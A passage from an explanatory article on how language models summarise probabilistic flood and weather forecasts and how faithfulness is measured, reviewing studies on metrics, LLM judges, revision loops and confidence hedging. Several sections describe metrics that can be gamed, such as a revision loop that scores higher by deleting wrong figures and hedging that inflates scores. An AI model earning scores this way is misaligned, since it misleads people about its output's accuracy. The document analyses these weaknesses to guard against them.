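Suppose the river service adds rainfall to its input. Of the 14 runs with more than 60 mm of rain, 10 flood, compared with 2 of the other 36. The conclusion "Heavy rain causes the flood" could still be wrong, because the wet runs may also be the warm ones, in which more snow melts. The service can check by simulating the 10 wet, flooding runs again with the same rain but no snowmelt. If only 3 of them still pass 4.0 m, the other 7 floods needed the meltwater as well.

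The permitted wording should therefore depend on the evidence in the input:

- **Only water levels:** no cause at all.
- **Rainfall for every run:** "Floods were more common in the wetter runs (10 of 14, compared with 2 of 36)."
- **Repeated runs without snowmelt:** "Without snowmelt, 7 of the 10 wet runs that flooded would have stayed below flood level."

The last sentence is still only about the model river. If the simulation handles snow badly, the real river may behave differently.

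### Trials and public failures

Met Office staff deliver nearly 300 text-based products and services, so the organisation has a strong reason to automate writing. Its Shipping Forecast trial, which remained outside normal operations, compared two ways of preparing the data. According to Government Transformation's *Case study*, one model received a day of hourly weather data encoded as video, and the other received the data as basic text descriptions. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, reports a 62% match with human wording for the text version and 52% for the video version. The result is consistent with the case for preparing the input in code, although the two versions also used different kinds of model. AWS also reports 83% accuracy for gale warnings, which is too low for sailors to rely on without a human check.

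Practical Boat Owner reports that a Met Office prototype drafted the forecast as accurately as the agency's meteorologists. That human standard is imperfect, since the Met Office says in *Smarter forecasts, safer seas* that its issued wind speed forecasts were 82% accurate in 2024, up from 72% in 2014.

Less careful use is already common. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that most US emergency agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but experts believe many staff use it anyway. Three recent failures reached the public, and each shows what can happen when someone skips one of the steps above, although none involved a language model summarising an ensemble.

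Mellen reports in *‘Whata Bod’* that a US National Weather Service office in Montana posted a wind forecast map of Idaho with several towns that AI had invented. The map gave one of them, "Orangeotild", a 10% chance of high winds. The agency said the office had used AI to draw the base map and quickly corrected it. An accurate probability is useless if the place doesn't exist, so place names should come from the data along with the numbers.

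In October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic of the winds that Hurricane Isaias might bring. He wanted local people to focus on the risk. Bittle quotes an expert who said that the graphic achieved this but "was not meteorologically accurate". A chatbot asked for an alarming picture will tend to produce one, whatever the forecast. A river service should therefore ask its model to report the 24%, and put any appeal for action in a separate sentence that a person has approved.

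The third case involved no forecasting system. In July 2026, Beijing News reported that a Chinese public service platform had texted residents an AI-generated warning of extreme rain that differed greatly from the official forecast (王 (2026), *乱发AI生成的暴雨预警，一平台被查处*). The AI had assembled the warning from scattered information online, and nobody had checked it with the local weather service. The authorities ordered the platform to stop issuing forecasts and delete those it had published. China's weather administration says that anyone who uses AI for weather content must check it against official data and name the station that issued the forecast and the time of issue. The river service can meet the same standard by adding two slots, one for the station and one for the time of issue.

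## Checking the text against the data

China requires someone to check AI weather texts against official data. This is easy when a template produced the text, because a program can compare the few filled slots with the ensemble. When a language model writes freely, the checker must first work out what the text claims. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for texts about plain facts such as sports results or biographies, so the methods need some adapting for probabilities.

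### A draft to score

Suppose the model writes this, under a heading that gives the gauge and the dates:

> The river will most likely peak near 3.1 m. Flooding is unlikely, with a 24% chance. Levels could reach 4.6 m because of snowmelt.

The draft makes five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The peak will most likely be near 3.1 m | The median is 3.1 m | Yes |
| Flooding is unlikely | The lookup table gives "unlikely" for 12 of 50 runs | Yes |
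| The chance is 24% | 12/50 | Yes |
| Levels could reach 4.6 m | The 90% interval ends there | Yes |
| Snowmelt would be the cause | The data hold only water levels | No |

Precision is the share of claims that the data support, which here is 4/5, or 80%. A strict editor might also dispute the first claim, because "most likely" describes the level around which the most runs peak, which may not be the median.

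The town's list of required contents gives a different picture.

| Required | In the draft | Conveyed in full? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flooding | 24% | Yes |
| Central estimate | 3.1 m | Yes |
| 90% interval | Only the upper end, with no mention of 90% | No |
| Flood level | Nothing | No |
| Known limits | Nothing | No |

Coverage is 2/5, or 40%. Researchers often combine precision *P* with coverage, which they call recall (*R*), in an F1 score:

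$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.4} \approx 0.53$$

A draft with 40% precision and 80% coverage would also score 0.53, although it would be much more dangerous. Reporting precision and coverage separately is better.

### Overlap with a reference text

The oldest automatic metrics compare the draft with a reference text that a person wrote from the same data. BLEU measures how many of the draft's words and short word sequences also appear in the reference. ROUGE mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the draft. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers rely on such metrics because asking people to judge the output after every small change to a system costs too much.

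Counting shared words can score a wrong summary above a faithful one. If the reference is "There is a 24% chance that the river will flood", the wrong sentence "There is a 42% chance that the river will flood" shares nine of its ten words with it and scores 90%. The faithful sentence "In 12 of 50 runs the water passes 4.0 m" shares only "the" and scores 10%.

Newer metrics compare meanings instead of words, but they can miss serious errors too. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) tested this on texts that explain predictions, such as why a statistical model predicts that a student will pass an exam. The language model that writes the explanation gets a table of features, such as past failures or absences, with a SHAP value for each one that measures how much it raised or lowered the prediction.

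The researchers reversed the features' order of importance in the table and flipped the direction of every effect, then had four language models write explanations from it. The share of features with the correct rank fell from 82–98% to 1–6%. Similarity to explanations written by people started at about 0.92–0.93 out of 1 and fell by no more than about 0.01. The similarity score mostly measured whether the texts covered the same subjects, which they still did.

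### Counting the data as well

Dhingra and colleagues designed a metric called PARENT for references that don't match the data exactly. A human forecaster may mention saturated ground after looking out of the window, and may leave out the median. Let *D* be the phrases in the draft, *R* those in the reference and *T* those that the data support. In simplified form,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap (R \cup T)|}{|D|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap R \cap T|}{|R \cap T|}$$

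PARENT's precision counts a phrase in the draft as correct if either the reference or the data support it, so the median counts as correct. Recall covers only the parts of the reference that the data support, so leaving out the saturated ground doesn't lower the draft's score. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that a separate model identifies which phrases the data support, and that PARENT combines precision and recall in an F-score.

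PARENT's recall would also have excluded most of the numbers that Singh and colleagues' model failed to reproduce, because those numbers were about days outside the model's input.

However, if the human reference and the model's draft both mention saturated ground, PARENT gives the draft full credit for that claim even when it isn't in the data. A later version, PARENT-T, avoids this by ignoring the reference and checking the draft against the data alone, but it rewards a draft for mentioning as much of the data as possible, whether or not anyone needs it. *ToTTo* (2020), which introduces a collection of Wikipedia tables with highlighted cells, adapts PARENT so that the extra reward for using the table applies only to the highlighted cells. A flood service could highlight the figures on the town's list.

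All these versions still compare short phrases. "There is a 24% chance that the river will stay below flood level" consists almost entirely of supported phrases, but it reverses the forecast. The figure also has to appear in the data. If the data are a list of 50 peaks, a script has to calculate the 24% first.

### Extracting the facts

A more direct method is to turn the text back into data. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman and colleagues (2017) trained a program to extract facts from generated texts and compare them with the source. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) represents each fact as an entity, a value and a type. For the river, one fact would have the town gauge as its entity, 24% as its value, and the chance of passing 4.0 m as its type.

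If *E* is the set of extracted facts, *S* the facts in the source and *G* the facts that the text should contain, the main measures are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|E \cap S|}{|E|} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{|E \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Both papers take *G* from a human reference text. The town doesn't need one, because its list already says what belongs in *G*.

This approach shows which fact failed, so an editor can correct it. However, it checks only the kinds of fact that the program can extract. If the program extracts values and probability words but not causes, it will find four facts in the draft, match all four, and report 100% accuracy, leaving the snowmelt out of the calculation.

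### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used a model trained to recognise this relation. Simple templates first turn the data into sentences, such as "The chance of passing 4.0 m is 24%." The model then answers two questions:

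1. **Do the data entail the draft?** If not, the draft has added or changed something. "Because of snowmelt" fails here.
2. **Does the draft entail each sentence about the data?** If not, the draft has left something out. The flood level and the lower end of the interval fail here.

A service needs to check for both additions and omissions, because vague wording can pass the first check and fail the second. "The river could flood" follows from a 24% chance, so it passes the check for additions. But it also follows from a 5% or a 90% chance, so readers can't work out the 24% figure from it, and it fails the check for omissions.

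A change that raises a model's word-overlap score can lower its entailment score. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, had a model called LLaDA describe tables from the ToTTo collection. They measured word overlap with human references using BLEU, and used an entailment score to measure how well the tables supported the text. When they added five worked examples to the prompt, BLEU rose from 11.3 to 22.0, but the entailment score fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Further training on such tables raised BLEU to 24.2 and lowered the entailment score to 0.36.

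The researchers also read a small sample of 30 texts from each version. They judged 47% faithful before the extra training and 27% after it. The trained version often wrote a fluent sentence about the right table but used a wrong name. Merimi and colleagues warn that such a text can still get a fairly high entailment score. The equivalent in a flood bulletin would be giving 4.6 m as the flood level.

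### Marking the errors

The most trusted method is to have people read each text and mark every mistake. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes such a procedure and proposes that developers use it to validate cheaper ones. Human checking is too slow for a daily bulletin, so researchers increasingly give the task to an LLM judge, a language model that grades text.

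*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Each judge received the source data and the generated text, but no human-written reference text, and marked each faulty passage as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other. In the river draft, a judge should mark "because of snowmelt" as not checkable. It might also mark "could reach 4.6 m" as misleading, because some readers will think 4.6 m is the maximum, although two or three runs go higher.

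People then marked 240 of the texts. GPT-5.1's average scores for the different writing systems had a correlation above 0.90 with theirs. The human markers agreed well with each other about incorrect facts but poorly about what was misleading or not checkable. This is a problem for probabilistic summaries, because errors such as omitting the spread of outcomes or inventing a cause often fall into those two categories. A judge may therefore be good enough to choose between two language models but not to approve an individual bulletin by itself.

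Counting errors also favours texts that say little, so Song and colleagues had the judges score coverage separately. They found that their best small models hadn't reduced errors by leaving things out.

Weather was the hardest of the five subjects for every Qwen model tested. Qwen3 32B averaged 2.5 errors per weather report and 1.0 or fewer on each of the other subjects. The weather inputs averaged about 3,300 tokens, so the result is consistent with the argument for calculating a few figures in code before the model starts writing. But the weather reports also had to summarise a long series of values, which is harder than describing a single object.

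### When the judge creates the finding

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested whether models write less faithfully when the data contradict what they have learned. The team collected 1,023 sets of true facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. They made false versions of most sets by swapping in other real names, places and dates, and fictional versions with invented ones. Nine open models turned the data into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers.

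This produced 102,492 texts, and LLM judges scored each from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts about false data scored 0.049 points lower than texts about true data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the difference on the same texts was 0.177 points. A team that used only DeepSeek could have reported a clear weakness in the writers, even though most of the difference came from the judge.

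The researchers caught this because they had also scored some texts themselves. They tuned the judge's instructions on 540 of these, using DeepSeek, then tested five set-ups on another 108. The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more than small ones. It is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement on the 540 tuning texts | Agreement on the 108 new texts |
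|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

DeepSeek did worse on new texts, which suggests that the instructions had been fitted too closely to the tuning sample. Claude Opus 5 matched human judgments most closely but was too expensive to use on the full set, so the researchers chose Kimi.

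Even Kimi's small penalty of 0.049 may not be real. On the texts that people had scored, Kimi's scores were too high by 0.35 points when the data were true but by only 0.16 when they were false. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the penalty. We can't simply subtract it from the penalty, because the sample deliberately included a larger share of bad texts than the full set, but a bias of this size could easily account for the whole penalty.

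A flood service that uses a judge to compare two styles of bulletin can make the same mistake. If the judge gives higher scores to bulletins with more numbers, those bulletins will seem more faithful even when they aren't. The service can have people score 50 bulletins in each style and see how far the judge's scores differ from theirs. If the judge scores one style 0.3 points too high and the other 0.1 points too high, a 0.2-point lead for the first style is no evidence that it is more faithful. The service should also run the judge twice, because 9% of Kimi's scores and 11% of DeepSeek's changed when the researchers repeated the same request.

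The large models scored almost as well when writing from false data (4.92 on average) as from true data (4.94), though there were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout, for example, was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the real date, 1620. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative hardly changed the average score, so a service still has to check for such substitutions.

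### Do larger models write more faithfully?

Kochelka and colleagues found that faithfulness generally rose with size, from 3.49 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 4.96 for one with 120 billion. The title of an earlier paper seems to contradict this: Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, tested three older families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. But "exponentially" describes the shape of their curve, and the curve mostly goes down:

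$$\text{inconsistency} = C e^{\beta x} + D$$

Here *x* is the model's size in billions of parameters, *D* is the inconsistency that remains however large the model gets, and *β* was between −1.8 and −0.6 wherever the curve fitted well. If *β* is −1, going from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters removes 95% of the inconsistency above *D*. Mahapatra and colleagues conclude that inconsistency falls quickly up to about 3 or 4 billion parameters and then levels off.

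Inconsistency rose with model size in some tests on two collections of short texts, one about restaurants and one about video games. This happened only when the software searched for the most probable wording instead of sampling from several options. The researchers suggest that this search may reinforce errors from the training data, or that larger models may fit such narrow subjects too closely.

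The two papers' results broadly agree in direction, though Kochelka and colleagues saw gains well beyond 4 billion parameters. Much of the gap between their small and large models comes from Upper Sorbian, where the small ones averaged 1.43 and the large ones 4.85. In English, small models averaged 4.70, medium ones 4.94 and large ones 4.97. Mahapatra and colleagues had also trained every model on the task first, which probably helped the small ones. For an English flood bulletin, a very large model may be little better at copying simple facts. Neither group tested whether it would be better at describing probabilities.

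### A score that is too easy to earn

The fidelity score that Singh and colleagues used, on which their model got 0.94 out of 1, is the average of three checks:

- **Temperature:** full marks if any number in the text is within 3°F of the input temperature, and half marks if one is within 10°F.
- **Wind:** the correct direction appears somewhere in the text.
- **Pressure:** the text describes the pressure correctly, for example as high when it is above 1,020 hPa.

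A check that looks only for a number close to the input value can give credit for a number that measures something else. If the input temperature is 68°F, a text containing "a 70% chance of rain" gets full marks for temperature. A text that wrongly gives the temperature as 40°F also gets full marks if it mentions "gusts up to 70 mph". A long discussion contains so many numbers that one will often be close enough by accident. A similar rule for the river would accept "25 households live near the water" as evidence that the bulletin gives a 24% chance of flooding.

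Singh and colleagues also used the temperature rule as a reward during training, but the reward was at its maximum from the first of 3,349 steps, so the model had nothing left to learn from it. They attribute this to the model already writing temperatures close to the input, but acknowledge that a model could also earn the reward by listing a wide range of temperatures.

The fidelity score still rose from 0.88 to 0.94 during training. The temperature check was already close to its maximum, so most of that gain must have come from mentioning the right wind direction and describing the pressure correctly. These improvements are real but don't concern probability. None of the benchmark's three metrics measures the ensemble's spread, and no forecaster evaluated the texts.

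Before relying on a metric, a service can look for such weaknesses by trying to cheat it. The service writes an obviously useless bulletin, such as a list of every number from 1 to 100, and sees how it scores. It then takes a good bulletin, changes 24% to 42%, and checks that the score drops.

### Sending the errors back

A checker is more useful if the writer can act on what it finds. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) presents a revision loop for the same kind of explanation that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues studied. Each text has to describe the four most important features in the right order.

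The loop works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the text and extracts three things for each feature: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and its value, such as five past failures.
2. A simple program compares these with the original table. No language model takes part in the comparison.
3. The program reports each mismatch, for example that the feature "savings" has an error in its value.
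4. The writing model revises the text, and the loop starts again.

He and Martens began with 100 texts from an older DeepSeek model, choosing the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. They tested five versions of the loop with five language models. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the basic loop above, reduced the number of unfaithful texts from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after a second, a 90% reduction. The researchers call this three rounds because they count the initial check.

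The 90% comes from the same checker that guided the revisions, so it doesn't account for errors the checker missed. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had tested a similar checker using GPT-4o. It flagged all 60 texts written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct texts written by people. That is a good result, but scrambling usually put several errors into each text, and a checker needs to detect only one of them. A single wrong sign in an otherwise correct text is harder to detect.

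The failures are as useful as the successes:

- **Vague feedback.** One text about credit risk kept its wrong value because the checker reported an error in "savings" without giving the correct figure. This was a bigger problem for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had 14 unfaithful texts left with vague feedback but only 5 when the feedback explained what to change.
- **False alarms.** The extracting model struggled with phrases such as "slightly improved" and "a minor boost", which don't show clearly which feature mattered more. Majority votes among five models helped most of the loops, but made DeepSeek's worse because weaker models outvoted it.
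- **Misdirected feedback.** One text described the least important feature as "most critically" important. The checker noticed the wrong rank, but the feedback told the writer to reorder sentences that were already in the right order, so nothing changed.
- **Editing for style.** With another model suggesting ways to make the text flow better, 28 texts were still unfaithful at the end in one version and 25 in another. The style editor wanted to group all the positive features together, for instance, which broke the order of importance.

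In a test with ten rounds, most models stopped improving after the second revision, and most of the errors still flagged were false alarms.

The scoring rule has a gap that matters more for forecasts than for student grades. He and Martens count a value as correct if the text doesn't mention it, because they don't require every figure. Suppose that a text gives three of the four values and gets one wrong. It scores

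$$\frac{2 \text{ correct} + 1 \text{ unstated}}{4} = 75\%$$

If the writer deletes the incorrect value instead of correcting it, the score rises to 100%. A loop with this rule could turn "a 42% chance of flooding" into "some chance of flooding" and report success.

### Extracting probabilities

Rank, sign and value aren't enough to check a flood bulletin. A probability belongs to a particular event, and the same 4.6 m can be the top of an interval or a wrongly stated maximum. The extraction therefore needs more fields. (A summary of a language model's own possible answers needs other metrics, since there is no table to compare it with.)

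| Field | In the draft | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event, place and period | Flooding at the town gauge, on the dates in the heading | Must match the forecast |
| Direction | Above flood level | Must match the probability |
| Stated probability | 24% | Must equal 12/50 after rounding |
| Probability word | "unlikely" | Must match the lookup table |
| Each level and its role | 3.1 m as the centre, 4.6 m as a possible level | Both the number and the role must match |
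| Share of runs in the interval | Missing | Must be 90% |
| Flood level | Missing | Must be 4.0 m |
| Cause | Snowmelt | Must be in the input |
| Known limits | Missing | Must match the input |

A missing field counts as an omission only if it is on the town's list. Otherwise it is neutral. The rounding rule should accept "about one in four" but not "about one in five", because the town puts up its barrier when the chance is above 20%. The check also has to match each number to the right field, so that 25 households isn't accepted as a 25% chance.

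The service can test this checker by planting one error at a time in correct bulletins. It might change 24% to 76%, swap "above" for "below", call 4.6 m the highest possible level, or delete the flood level. It also needs to run the checker on correct bulletins with unusual wording to see how often it raises a false alarm. If the checker catches all of 60 planted errors, it could still miss about 5% of similar ones, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of tests.

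For the draft, the feedback would be to delete the snowmelt, give the whole interval and its 90% label, and add the flood level and the limits. It should include the correct figures so that the writer doesn't have to look for them. A good revision would be:

> There is a 24% chance that the river will pass flood level (4.0 m), so flooding is unlikely. The median peak across the 50 runs is 3.1 m, and 90% of runs peak between 2.2 m and 4.6 m. Another 50 runs could easily have given 18% or 30%. The river model has no data on frozen ground.

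The checker then has to reread the whole bulletin, because a revision can introduce an error into a sentence that was correct. Any editing for style should come before this last check.

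## When the probabilistic system is the language model itself

An editor can check a flood bulletin because the 50 forecast runs are on record. Suppose the editor also wants to say when the river last flooded the town. The date isn't in the forecast data, so the editor asks a language model, which replies, "It last flooded in 1998." The editor asks the same question 20 more times and gets 1998 thirteen times, 2002 five times and 1987 twice, a spread the first reply gave no sign of. Here the probabilistic system is the language model itself, and there is no table to check the reply against.

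### Estimating the spread by sampling

A model's probability for an answer is split among many wordings with the same meaning, such as "1998", "In 1998" and "The last flood was in 1998". There are too many wordings to add up their probabilities, so researchers usually estimate the model's confidence by sampling. They ask the question many times, group the answers by meaning and count them. In the example, 13 of 20 answers agree with the first reply, so the estimated confidence is 65%, with a standard error of about 11 points.

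The river's 24% exists before anybody writes about it, and everyone who counts the runs gets the same result. The 65%, by contrast, depends on how the editor words the question and on the temperature setting. Near a temperature of zero, the model would give almost the same answer every time.

The 65% also describes the model's answers, so the date may be wrong even if all 20 agree. Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten prompts with known odds, such as rolling a six-sided die. Both models always gave a possible result, but their token probabilities consistently differed from the true odds.

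So 50 replies from a language model can't be used to estimate a probability the way 50 runs of a river model can. A language model that puts the chance of a flood at 24% could sensibly answer "no" every time someone asks whether the river will flood, and the share of "yes" answers would be zero. Anyone who wants the model's probability for an event has to ask for a number, as *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) does with choices in ethical dilemmas. In that test, the model also predicts, before it reasons about a dilemma, which probabilities it will give afterwards.

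### Confidence and decisiveness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for whether a reply sounds as sure as the model is. They split the reply into *n* claims and estimate two numbers for each. Confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that don't contradict the claim. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by the wording. The score is one minus the average gap:

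$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\text{decisiveness}_i - \text{confidence}_i|$$

An LLM judge estimates the decisiveness and decides which answers contradict each other. In the table, the decisiveness values are only illustrative.

| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It last flooded in 1998." | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| "It probably last flooded in 1998." | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
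| "Perhaps 1998, but I really don't know." | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The score falls when a reply hedges too much or too little. But it is an average over claims, so adding safe facts can raise it. If the first reply also says that the river runs through the town, and both numbers for that claim are 1, the score rises from 0.65 to 0.83, even though the claim about the date is as overconfident as before.

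Averaging over many questions can also give a high score to a model that never hedges, simply because it is usually confident. If its confidence is 0.9 on 90 questions and 0.1 on another ten, its average score is 0.82. Yona and colleagues therefore also use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence and gives every bin the same weight. The two groups in this example fall into separate bins, so the model's score drops to (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

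The tested models are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Google's first Gemini. Without special instructions, the models stated every answer as a fact and scored a cMFG between 0.52 and 0.57. With an instruction to hedge uncertain answers, Gemini Ultra achieved the best result, 0.70 on one of two question sets, but most results stayed below 0.60. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones firmly.

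### What a score of 0.5 means

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that current models typically score 0.5–0.7 on cMFG, and describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. A model that never hedges does score 0.5, but a model can score much higher even if its decisiveness is independent of its confidence.

Suppose it expresses every claim with the same decisiveness *d*, and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average gap is then

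$$\frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

If *d* is 1, the gap and the score are both 0.5. If *d* is 0.5, the gap falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 0.75. A model that began every answer with "there's a fifty-fifty chance that" would therefore beat every result Yona and colleagues reported.

A low cMFG shows a problem, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 could come from the model hedging everything a little more. To rule this out, researchers also need to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence.

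### A broader test with better prompts

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and other subjects. It compared a plain prompt with four that asked for uncertainty in different ways. With the plain prompt, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best prompt separately for each model and question set raised the range to 0.50–0.62. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 0.41 to 0.61, and GPT-4o mini from 0.45 to 0.52. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers chose the prompts after seeing the scores.

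The exact wording of the request hardly mattered. Twelve more elaborate strategies, such as giving examples or assigning the model a personality, raised a model's average by at most 0.08 over a basic request to hedge. Liu and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across the question sets for 14 of the 16 models.

Methods for matching confidence to accuracy didn't reliably help either. Two of the three tested reduced cMFG to between 0.10 and 0.29. Some of these scores are suspiciously low, because even the worst possible hedging should score about 0.25 if a model makes one claim per answer and all ten bins contain answers. Some confidence levels were probably missing, which makes such scores hard to compare.

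The paper's own method, also called MetaFaith, has a language model write instructions inspired by metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. The instructions tell the answering model to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. In tests on 14 models, they improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers from a simple request for uncertainty.

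MetaFaith is easy to try because it needs no training or access to the model's internals. It is less certain whether the method makes the hedges more informative.

### Does a model use "probably" consistently?

A model's hedges could be useful even if the model uses them differently from people. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when its confidence was about 80%, people who read its output often could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences containing it.

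They then used these averages to predict the confidence behind new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 points when the new questions came from the same set, but by 26 when they came from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were off by only 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all stood for similar levels of confidence, so a reader could learn little from them. An editor who has learned how much confidence "probably" stands for in a model's answers about history can't assume that it stands for the same amount in answers about rivers.

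Most models seemed to keep their hedges in a similar order from one set to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they removed it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B.

They also tried a metacognitive prompt on four models, and it brought the average confidence behind different hedges even closer together. Some of MetaFaith's gains may therefore come from more hedging overall, which cMFG can reward.

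### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, often using phrases such as "wait" or "maybe". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such phrases match the model's confidence at each step, using seven models and five sets of problems. The kind of prompts that had helped ordinary models barely changed the average faithfulness score.

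In some cases, training a model to reason made its wording more hesitant without making it less confident, which would mislead a reader who took the hesitation as doubt. After such training, Llama 3.1 8B's decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its estimated confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89.

The result depends on how the model's confidence is estimated. Gani and colleagues used three methods. One uses token probabilities, one combines these with the model's internal activations, and one resamples each step. When QwQ 32B worked on a set of very hard expert questions, its average decisiveness was 0.55. The three estimates of its confidence were 0.61, 0.82 and 0.70, so its wording was too cautious by 6 to 27 points.

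This disagreement comes partly from scale. The token-probability method produces a number with no natural upper limit, which the researchers divide by 8 and cap at 1. A different divisor would give a different confidence. The methods also differ in which steps they rate as more confident. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence across steps was 0.45 for token probabilities, 0.21 for the combined method and 0.16 for resampling. An ensemble of river runs doesn't have this problem, because the runs that pass 4.0 m can be counted directly.

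### Describing all the possible answers

Even a hedge that matches the model's confidence exactly leaves out the alternatives. "It probably last flooded in 1998" fits a confidence of 65%, but it omits other answers the model might give, such as 2002 or 1987. Kirchhof and colleagues designed their SelfReflect metric for summaries that describe all of a model's possible answers. It measures how close a summary comes to predictive sufficiency, meaning that the summary is as useful as samples of the model's answers for predicting its next one.

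The metric works like a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. The model answers the question 50 times. Separately, it or another model writes the summary to be tested.
2. The model gives a fresh answer, and a program hides one word: "The river last flooded the town in ____."
3. A second language model, the judge, predicts the missing word from the summary. It then makes a separate prediction from the 50 samples.
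4. A program measures how far apart the two predictions are. The test repeats this for other words, 50 fresh answers per question and 1,000 questions per set.

Each prediction is a list of probabilities. The distance between two lists (the 1-Wasserstein distance) is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose the judge, after seeing the samples, gives 65% to 1998, 25% to 2002 and 10% to 1987. The next table shows invented predictions from three summaries.

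| Summary | 1998 | 2002 | 1987 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1998." | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.35 |
| "It was 1998 or 2002." | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| "Probably 1998, possibly 2002, less likely 1987." | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.05 |

Lower scores are better. Real scores are much closer together, partly because the program flattens the judge's predictions so that synonyms get some credit. The researchers multiply the scores by 1,000 to make them easier to read.

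In one of their examples, the model was asked who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. It usually answered Wilhelm Röntgen, but sometimes named Henri Becquerel, or Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman. A summary that named only Röntgen scored 102, where lower is better. Adding the other names improved the score to 84, and mentioning X-rays improved it to 78. A summary that listed all the names but called Becquerel the most likely scored 92, still better than naming Röntgen alone. That makes sense for a metric that rewards information about every answer, but someone who wanted only the most likely name would prefer the summary that named Röntgen alone, despite its worse score.

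### How good is the metric?

To test SelfReflect, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries of known quality. Good summaries covered the samples fully, bad ones had altered facts, and almost-good ones contained no errors but left out some possibilities or details. SelfReflect ranked the good summary above the bad one in 98.8% of cases, and an LLM judge did so in 98.3%. When the good summary was compared with an almost-good one, SelfReflect ranked the good one higher in 93.2% of cases, while the LLM judge did so in only 47.3%, which is close to chance.

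This is strong evidence that the metric detects omissions, which claim-by-claim checks miss. It is weaker evidence against LLM judges in general, because the judge was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, and a much stronger one might notice the omissions too. SelfReflect used the same model for its fill-in-the-blank test, so the comparison shows that, with a small model, the test works better than asking for a rating.

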